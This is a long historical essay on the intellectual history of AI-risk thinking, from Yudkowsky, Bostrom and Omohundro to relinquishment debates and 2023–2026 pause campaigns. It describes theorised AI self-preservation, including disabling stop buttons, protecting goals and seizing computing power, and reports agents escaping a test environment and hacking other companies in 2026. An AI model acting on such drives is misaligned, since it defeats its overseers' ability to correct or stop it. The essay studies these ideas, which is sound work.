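He began with the example of a punch in the nose. A person who is punched wants to hit back without having to think about it, because human ancestors who retaliated deterred their rivals and passed the impulse on to their descendants. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it, that "it" is a single thing someone can be hostile to, and that hitting back might change what other people do in future.

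Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation for why power corrupts well-meaning people. Suppose four equally able people want to lead a tribe. One admits that he wants the perks, and another promises only to do as well as anyone else. A third lies about her abilities, but the tribe is good at detecting lies. The fourth honestly overestimates himself, so he can make splendid promises without lying. Evolution therefore favours people who sincerely believe that their own rule would be best for everyone, but there is no particular reason to expect the same bias in a machine with a different origin.

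For the same reason, Yudkowsky called the resentful robot of early science fiction "outright silly". People resent low status because in small tribes status affected who ate and who had children. He wrote that an AI might still exterminate humanity but would not make speeches about humanity having had its time.

With this argument Yudkowsky discarded the revolt in *R.U.R.* and Susan Calvin's resentful robots, but he kept part of the older stories about literal obedience. In tales of djinns and devils, the servant twists a wish because it hates its master, and Yudkowsky considered hatred another human motive. In some golem stories, the creature fails to understand its orders, and digs a ditch ten miles long or polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. Wiener had listed both kinds of story together, but Yudkowsky treated only the golem's failure to understand as a model for machines.

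Yudkowsky argued that if a machine has no urge to rebel, piling on restraints is a mistake, because they would matter only after its goals had already gone wrong. He thought designers should work on the goals instead. Omohundro's later argument about self-protection still applies, though, because it does not depend on the machine feeling resentment.

The argument is strongest for a machine that programmers design from scratch. Yudkowsky argued that even if programmers could build AI only by imitating evolution, this would not reproduce human instincts unless it also reproduced the social pressures behind them. He did not consider a system that learns to imitate human writing, where resentment and self-justification are common. Such a system could pick up these behaviours without the history that produced them in people.

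In 2001 Yudkowsky still recommended some fiction, and the appendix to *Creating Friendly AI* lists films with accurate and inaccurate depictions of AI. He later became stricter. In a 2007 blog post, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he argued that *The Terminator* is not even weak evidence about AI, because a screenwriter chooses events to make a good story, whether or not they are likely. He added that a vivid film fixes people's attention on one detailed possibility out of a great many.

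Yudkowsky was right about probability. But novels such as *Colossus* also raise questions about why people give machines power, and readers who dismiss the story as evidence may dismiss those questions too. He continued to use genies to explain his ideas.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A machine that reliably keeps its goals still needs good ones. In May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want under better conditions. He warned readers not to enjoy the subject too much, because arguing about what the machine should do was easy and fun but would not matter until someone could make a machine do anything its designers intended. For example, a machine trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

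To explain the proposal, Yudkowsky described a man named Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A follows his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and argued that a wish-granting genie is safe only if it takes volition into account.

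Most choices depend on more than one missing fact. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

The machine would then look for agreement among these improved wishes, considering how strong and clear each wish was as well as how many people held it. A confused preference held by 60% of people might therefore lose to a firm one held by 10%. For example, among 100 people, if each of the 60 cared with a strength of 1 and each of the 10 with a strength of 7, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60. Yudkowsky did not provide such a scale, and whoever chose one would be deciding many disputes in advance.

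He did include some protections. The machine should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should give less weight to a wish the further it is from anything people would now recognise. If our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting cheesecake but not making everyone eat it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to combine, the newly built machine should stop and call a programmer.

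Williamson's humanoids also overrode what people said they wanted. Yudkowsky saw the risk, and wrote that nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He made an exception for the machine, arguing that it would predict people more accurately and would not share the human urge to interfere, though Fred would have no way to verify either claim.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *SIAI CV critique* that the proposal did not make clear how the machine would recognise people's volition. He preferred a continuing exchange between the machine and humanity to a single calculation of people's final wishes. Yudkowsky had meant the calculation only as a starting point, which people's combined volition could rewrite. In a June 2004 message to the SL4 list, he explained that this volition would make the decisions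 about the machine's own code, rather than being something outside the machine for it to satisfy. This answers the complaint about finality, but it gives living people no obvious way to object if the first calculation is wrong. Human values might also never converge.

Yudkowsky joked at the start of the essay that it would be out of date by late June, then added that this had taken two days. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought he had confused a starting procedure for the machine with a description of a good place to live. He therefore had a much narrower reason for disowning the essay than for disowning his work of the 1990s. He had rejected that earlier work because he no longer believed that intelligence would find the right goals unaided, and he did not go back to that belief.

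### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom approached the same danger from ethics. In "Existential Risks", a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He put a badly programmed superintelligence among the most serious such risks. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, he wrote, it might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

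He argued that people are bad at handling such risks because they usually learn from disasters, and nobody would be left to learn from one of these. Markets would not pay for protection either, since most of the benefit goes to future generations. As a guide to action, he proposed maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He thought it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%.

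In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying the settlement of space. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it could support 10²³ people at once. If each person lived a hundred years, every century of delay would prevent 10²³ lives. That is tens of trillions a second, though Bostrom gave the figure as roughly a hundred trillion. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would exceed 10²⁹ lives a second.

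Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although the figures seem to favor speed. Suppose a settled universe would last a billion years. Arriving a year late would lose one of those years, while reducing the risk of never arriving by one percentage point would gain 1% of them, or ten million years. Bostrom wrote in the paper that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman, 2023).

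This changed the subject of warnings about machines. Čapek had asked what becomes of people when nobody needs their work, and Weizenbaum wanted people to keep making certain decisions out of respect for those affected. In Bostrom's calculation, the approximately six billion people alive in 2003 count for less than a delay of one ten-thousandth of a second. An injury to their dignity would matter mainly if it was permanent or changed the odds for the future. His definition could cover a comfortable world in which people had permanently lost control, but the loss would count because it destroyed potential.

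The arithmetic also makes it matter less whether the future people are human. If machines could have lives worth living, replacing humanity with them might be no loss.

The calculation depends on the view that creating an extra happy person is good in much the same way as helping one who exists. Bostrom acknowledged that many people reject this, but replied that those who care only about people alive today should still want both speed and safety, because some of those people might live long enough to enjoy enormously better lives. On either view, calculating the value of one percentage point doesn't identify which project would deliver it.

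### Competing explanations of the turn to safety

Historians and critics disagree about why people who had badly wanted superintelligence began to write about its dangers. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) finds three ideas of who makes the future in American transhumanism since the 1960s: the individual who remakes himself, the market, and the rational adding-up of everyone's long-term interests. The documents fit this scheme quite well. More's principle of spontaneous order relied on the market, while Bostrom's 2003 paper largely adds up interests. But the scheme doesn't explain why a particular person moved from one position to another.

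Bell and Taillandier emphasise politics in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024). The Extropians wanted to escape the state, while Bostrom wanted governments and international bodies to coordinate against existential risks. In 2002 he wrote that preventing humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on violating national sovereignty. Max More was also moderating his views, and in 2000 he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

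This explanation fits Yudkowsky much less well. In 1999 he was ready to evade regulation. By the time of *Creating Friendly AI* he had turned to safety, but he still put a minus sign beside regulation and a plus sign beside selective support for Friendly AI.

Gleiberman makes the more serious accusation that transhumanists rebranded the same programme by talking about safety, and that admitting the dangers protected it from criticism. Her main evidence that this was a strategy is Hughes's 2002 paper, *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In the version he posted in January, Hughes advised the movement to distance itself from its anarcho-capitalist roots, and said it could attract a larger audience if it supported government action on "equity, safety and efficacy concerns". In an earlier post to the Extropian list, *Why democratic transhumanism*, he had argued that showing how to regulate technologies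 could "reassure the public".

The turn began before Hughes's paper. Bostrom and his collaborators had written about extinction in 1999, and *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in June 2001. Yudkowsky disliked Hughes's paper and denied its claim that Extropians dismissed risks. He said that he had probably been the most worried person on the list in an earlier debate about runaway nanotechnology.

A desire for acceptance helps explain the World Transhumanist Association, whose founders openly wanted academic respectability. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky also discussed which audiences to approach and suggested that introductory material might need a milder tone. But he saw no point in toning down the more advanced pages, since he expected opponents to accuse the group of plotting humanity's end anyway. The institute was also open about its enthusiasm in 2002. Gleiberman quotes its claim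 from that year that the singularity was the most effective way to spend money on doing good.

Her claim about the aim is better supported. Yudkowsky and Bostrom still wanted someone to build superintelligence, and Bostrom said years later that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever did. But people can want a technology and sincerely fear it, as patients may with a new drug that is still in trials. If optimism and expressions of worry both count as evidence of promotion, it is hard to see what a transhumanist could have written that would count against the charge.

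The participants say they changed their minds. Yudkowsky's 2008 account is a recollection, and people tend to remember their changes of mind as tidier than they were. But the earlier documents show changes in his plans as well as his language. In 1999 he wanted to make sure enough computing power would be available. By 2001, according to a summary in *Creating Friendly AI* by Alex_Altair, he thought more computing power made AI easier to build relative to Friendly AI, because programmers could succeed with less understanding. In 2004 he wrote that more computing power decreased "the technical brilliance required to wipe out the human species". A desire for better publicity alone would have given him little reason to turn against faster computers.

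The change was also gradual. Yudkowsky feared extinction before he feared AI, and he kept planning to build a superintelligence after he began to fear AI. The Singularity Institute eventually stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on its dangers, but Burden and colleagues could not establish when.

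## Refusing to build as an answer to the danger

Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped that someone would build a safe superintelligence. In April 2000 the computer engineer Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that some technologies are too dangerous for anyone to build. He proposed giving them up, which he called relinquishment.

Relinquishment means deciding not to build a technology because of its dangers. Regulators, by contrast, let people build it under certain rules, and safety engineers try to improve its design. A delay can look like relinquishment while it lasts, but people who ask for a delay give a date or condition for resuming.

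Alaga and Schuett proposed a conditional delay in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work until they have adequate precautions. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Someone can support such a pause and still expect developers to finish every model eventually. But if nobody knows how to meet the condition for resuming, the delay amounts to relinquishment.

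### Butler, Wiener and *Dune*

In his 1863 letter, Butler called on people to destroy every machine, without exception, and return to "the primeval condition of the race". If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection proved that "the mischief is already done" and that people were already slaves. This argument is clever but too easy, since people can be unable to give something up, as with electricity, without being ruled by it.

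Anyone who wants to give up a technology has to decide where it begins, a practical difficulty that Butler described in *Erewhon*. The Erewhonians agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, but only after years of wrangling over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used.

Wiener tried refusing on his own. After the Second World War, an engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the military. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies the engineer's employer as Boeing. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act", and that such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He did not expect to publish any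 future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener's refusal kept very little from Boeing, because the engineer could get the paper from the government. Wiener admitted that he could only protest "pro forma" about work he had already done. In *Pure Science*, an article for the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use.

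Wiener soon doubted that scientists could suppress the new technology. In a passage of *Cybernetics* written later that year and reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he argued that suppression would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He concluded that scientists should explain the danger to the public and confine their own work to fields far from war and exploitation. According to Triclot, Wiener left computer research, where most of the money came from military agencies, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. He and Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union, also considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but nothing came of it.

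Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a society gave up thinking machines. According to the novel's glossary, quoted by Sci Phi Journal, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed computers and conscious robots over nearly a century. Its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

The reason for the ban is closer to Wiener's fear of a small group with machines than to Butler's fear of the machines themselves. In a line quoted in Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI*, a character says that people had handed their thinking to machines, hoping to become free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". After the ban, specially trained people do the work of computers, but Herbert's characters are still not free. An emperor and a few noble families rule them, much as the men with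 machines had.

Sci Phi Journal states that Herbert named the crusade after Samuel Butler, and *A Butlerian Hauntology*, a scholarly article on the novel's background, traces it to "The Book of the Machines". A connection to Butler seems likely, given the name and the similar plot, but the novel does not explain the name, and some readers deny the connection.

### From Ellul to Joy

The route from Ellul's criticism of technique to Joy's essay is better documented. Its most important link is Theodore Kaczynski, who planted or posted sixteen bombs between 1978 and 1995. He murdered computer shop owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser and forestry association head Gilbert Murray, and injured twenty-three other people. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if newspapers published his essay "Industrial Society and Its Future", and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* agreed.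 The essay got most of its readers because of the murders. Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas in it, which led to Kaczynski's arrest.

Kaczynski had read Ellul's book in translation years earlier. He later recalled his delight at finding someone who said what he had already been thinking. The political theorist Sean Fleming, who studied Kaczynski's papers, traced the essay's main ideas to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. From Ellul, Kaczynski took the claim that the technological system develops according to its own requirements and that people are made to adapt to it. He left out Ellul's Christianity and rejection of violence, and called for a revolution to destroy industrial society.

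In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted three of the essay's 232 paragraphs and named their author only on the next page. Kaczynski argued in them that machines could end up in control without seizing power or being handed it. Machines would make better decisions than people, so people would let them make more. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make.

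Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control. A small elite would own the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. It might exterminate everyone else, or persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kinder elite might give people hobbies and "treatment" for dissatisfaction, which would reduce them to "the status of domestic animals". Butler had used the same comparison, but that alone does not show that Kaczynski took it from him.

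The excerpt stops just before Kaczynski argues that people would lose their freedom even if AI research failed. It also omits his claim that people can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because advances in one field, such as modern medicine, depend on progress in many others. Read alone, the three paragraphs look like a warning about intelligent machines, but the full essay attacks industrial society.

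Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and left with part of the unpublished book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described being troubled by the passage before he found out who had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

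Joy reprinted the passage but used little of it in his argument. He treated it as an example of unintended consequences, like bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. He mainly feared that individuals or small groups would release something that copies itself, on purpose or by accident. His essay does not mention Ellul and keeps almost nothing of Ellul's idea that a whole society can lose control by preferring efficiency. Joy also proposed a different remedy, giving up only the most dangerous technologies, which Kaczynski had considered impossible.

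### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. Unlike a bomb, an engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to require little besides knowledge. Companies were also developing them for profit, so competition would push the work forward.

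Joy expected that by 2030 mass-produced computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. Such a robot might soon make improved copies of itself. He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, so he doubted that engineers would get something so much harder right.

Joy then considered other ways to survive. He thought settling space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would protect living things much as an immune system does. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living things instead. The remaining option was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

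This reasoning works only if Joy considered every serious alternative, but he hardly discussed safer design. He mentioned Moravec's idea of laws requiring robots to be "nice" and put Asimov's laws in an endnote, but did not explain why better versions of these laws would fail.

Joy's best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. These weapons were hard to invent but would be easy to copy, so the United States would have been creating new threats to itself. The reasoning is good, but the precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Biological weapons were also easier for the United States to give up because it had nuclear weapons and there was no consumer market for biological ones.

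Joy recognised that commercial technologies would be harder to give up. Inspectors would have to look inside companies on an unprecedented scale, which would threaten trade secrets and privacy. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal cost. He was also thinking of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who began because they feared Hitler might build one first. Most kept working after Germany surrendered, probably because the first test was so close.

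### Kurzweil, Brown and Duguid

The Extropians replied within weeks. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More complained that Joy had not studied earlier work on the subject and called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about many of the dangers, but argued that relinquishment would mean giving up cures for disease and ways to reduce poverty and pollution. He also thought it would be almost impossible to enforce. Nanotechnology would be the combined result of thousands of projects that were making devices smaller, so nobody could stop it without stopping most technical progress. He thought only a totalitarian government could attempt that, and that the work would continue underground among the least responsible people. Wiener had made much the same point in 1947.

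Kurzweil did accept narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. This brings him closer to Joy, who never gave a precise list of what to relinquish. Kurzweil also argued that defences against computer viruses had worked fairly well, but Joy had already pointed out that a virus can at worst disable a machine or a network, while a self-copying organism could do much greater physical harm.

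John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid objected that Joy's forecast ignored how governments, courts, markets and protesters affect what happens to an invention. Genetically modified food had recently looked unstoppable, but public opposition had slowed it.

Brown and Duguid's example is good evidence against the idea that technology follows a fixed course. It is less reassuring about safety, because people usually organise against a technology after they have seen it, and Joy feared that the first serious accident might be too large to learn from. Brown and Duguid also unintentionally gave some support to relinquishment, since institutions that can slow an invention may sometimes be able to stop it.

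### The argument that someone will build it

Supporters of Friendly AI answered that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should make sure it is built well. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will eventually be able to build a superintelligence, and many people will want to.
2. Nobody can stop all of them.
3. A careful builder is more likely than a careless one to make a safe machine.
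4. Careful people can join the race without making it much more dangerous.

The first premise looks reasonable, given how much companies now spend on trying. The second is less certain. A company that stops alone will probably lose its place to a competitor, but companies and governments might still be able to stop together. If each company continues only because it expects the others to, a reliable agreement might lead them all to stop.

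Bostrom gave a more careful version of the second premise in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought it would probably be impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a watertight ban would be extremely difficult, at least for technologies that do not need "rare materials or large manufacturing plants". This exception matters because companies now train the leading AI models in huge data centres, using chips that only a few factories can make. In this respect, AI is more like nuclear weapons than Joy expected. A ban may become harder to enforce, since better methods could reduce the number of chips needed and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it. But even a ban that eventually fails could give researchers years to work on safety.

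Human cloning also shows that a technology can be possible without people using it. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has convincingly shown that they have cloned a person. But demand for human clones is low, so this is weak evidence that people would refuse to build something as profitable as AI.

The third premise assumes that careful builders know enough for their care to make a difference. The fourth can fail even if they do know enough. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence first, and its competitors have a 40% chance. If the company stays out, the risk is 40%. If it joins and has a one in four chance of building it first, the risk falls to 35%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and this adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, the total rises to 45%, which is higher than if the company had stayed out,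 even though it is still safer than its competitors.

Wiener accepted a premise much like the second, but he chose to publicize the danger and do different work rather than try to build the machines first. A person may have good reasons not to help build a dangerous technology, even if somebody else is certain to build it.

### Calls to pause or prohibit, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs to use the pause to develop shared safety rules, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

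The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" combined several older fears. In the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", develop minds that might replace humans, or let machines spread propaganda. It added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

No leading lab stopped. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that critics of such warnings want more attention given to present problems, including the power of large technology companies and society's dependence on their infrastructure. Their complaint about priorities is fair, but a pause would have restrained some of the same companies.

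Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide by treaty, put powerful AI chips under international monitoring, and ban research that makes such systems easier to build. They accepted the use of force against violators, including attacks on data centres.

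Yudkowsky had once planned to move his project abroad if regulators interfered. He and Soares now argued that developers train modern AI systems without understanding what goals the systems will end up with. If they are right, the third premise fails, because even a careful builder would not know how to make a safe superintelligence. Their proposal is the closest of these appeals to Joy's, but it covers only superintelligence, not genetic engineering or nanotechnology.

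In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Other signatories from outside technology included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

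The second condition gives the public a veto even if researchers solve the technical problem. Someone who fears unemployment or rule by a few companies could therefore sign even if they don't worry about a machine escaping control. In the institute's own poll, 64% of respondents agreed with the prohibition and 5% supported the existing approach.

The request in July 2026 was milder, but it came from people building the systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can evidently stop for a while on its own, but that doesn't show it could sustain a long pause while its competitors continued.

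A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the request. According to an early count quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

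Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was sensible because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. Soares complained that it hid the danger. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, not begin by praising the better commutes it might provide. Both men may be right, since vague wording attracts signatures but leaves governments free to do very little.

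Individuals also continued to refuse. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Coxon's post received more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the audience, and notes that the post's reach does not make its claim more credible. As with Wiener's refusal, the publicity mattered much more than the loss of one person's work.

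That month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the leading companies to work together to pace AI development, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). The companies' employees had just asked the government for help because no company could slow down alone. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, an obstacle that Donald Michael noticed in 1962 and that Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI employees who signed in July, mentioned again.

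## Turning a worry into research problems, 2004 to 2016

Anyone who doubts that a ban on superintelligence would hold needs to know how to build superintelligence safely. In 2004 a researcher could do very little to work that out. Yudkowsky had proposed that the machine should follow humanity's improved wishes, but he had no way to calculate those wishes or to tell whether a machine had got them right.

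Researchers can work on a fear once they have an agent with an objective, a failure they can state exactly and a test of whether a remedy succeeds. The fear that machines may come to rule us provides none of these, but they can study the narrower claim that a machine rewarded only for finishing its task will take extra steps to disable its own stop button. A mathematician can write down the scoring rule, calculate what the machine would do and see whether a different rule changes its behavior.

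### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal will still be harmful unless its designers are very careful. In March 2008 he presented the argument at a conference in Memphis, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

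Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, however its makers built it. A chess-playing robot, for example, would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also have reasons to break into other machines for computing power that would improve its game, and to rewrite its own software to play better in every future game. But a rewrite that changed its goal might stop it from playing chess, so it would have a reason to protect that goal too. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

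Omohundro also explained why such a machine would have consistent goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. According to a standard theorem in economics, an agent that avoids such losses acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. He thought a self-improving machine would find and remove its own inconsistencies. If so, researchers could use ordinary decision theory to predict a good deal about it before anyone had built it.

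People are a counterexample to part of this, since they are intelligent but often inconsistent. An agent may also lose very little by being inconsistent if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro identified a reason for a machine to become more consistent, but that reason may be weak.

In the talk, Omohundro also described an exception to the rule that machines will protect their goals. Yudkowsky had used retaliation as an example of a human instinct that a machine would probably lack. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, pointed out that even a machine that felt no resentment might give itself the goal of punishing anyone who harmed it, and then reveal that goal to deter attackers.

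*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space of possibilities it searches. This is a good reason not to worry about ordinary chess programs, which search positions on a board that has no off switch. It doesn't apply to a system that can represent its own computer and the people who run it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 could evidently act on other companies' computers, but their escape alone does not show that they were protecting themselves or gathering resources.

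### Bostrom's two theses

Omohundro left open what a machine's final goal might be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under this thesis, a superintelligence could use all of that skill to count grains of sand.

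Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever ability lets a being recognise moral facts and act on them. He was answering the view, held by many people and by Yudkowsky in the 1990s, that a very intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning around it, for example by scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

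Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These include staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people file their tax returns to avoid trouble.

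Even a machine with a modest goal may seek more resources. Suppose it has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still slightly increase its confidence that it counted correctly, and if there is no penalty for using resources, it has a reason to keep acquiring them for further checks.

The two theses replaced the causes in earlier writing, such as revolt in *R.U.R.* and generations of competition in Butler. Bostrom's argument could apply to a single new machine with no grievance and no ancestors. He also warned against attributing human motives to machines, quoting Yudkowsky on science fiction magazine covers that showed a monster from another planet carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently made the same mistake by assuming that a giant insect would find her attractive.

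Removing malice made the argument more general, but neither thesis shows how likely a disaster is. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers will produce. The convergence thesis depends on the machine's situation, since a weak machine among strong rivals may do best by cooperating. Bostrom saw a danger even in this cooperation, because a machine that behaves well only because it benefits may stop when circumstances change.

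### The AAAI panel and *Superintelligence*

In the year of Omohundro's talk, the main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), began a panel study of the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's distant future. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

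AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are not among them. But at least one member, Oren Etzioni, had written about controlling machines. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had urged researchers to find a formal version of Asimov's First Law.

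The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. One subgroup considered popular fears, another near-term problems, and a third ethics and law. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI with the biology of 1975, which was moving so fast that researchers had paused some experiments. They wrote that AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

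The panel treated popular fears mainly as a problem of public understanding. Horvitz and Selman grouped Kurzweil's hopes for a singularity with films about rebellious robots, because both involved a loss of control that frightened people. The subgroup suggested explaining to the public "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing attention to nearer problems. But some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better. It is hard to see how the panel could be confident that something was unlikely when its members had not settled what it was. The interim report cites slow progress as a reason for calm but does not address Omohundro's argument, which does not depend on when such machines arrive.

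The panel's practical advice was better. Members wanted ways to understand and verify the range of a complex system's behavior. They also wanted systems that could explain their goals and pass control smoothly back to people. They warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that could learn and reason about its victims.

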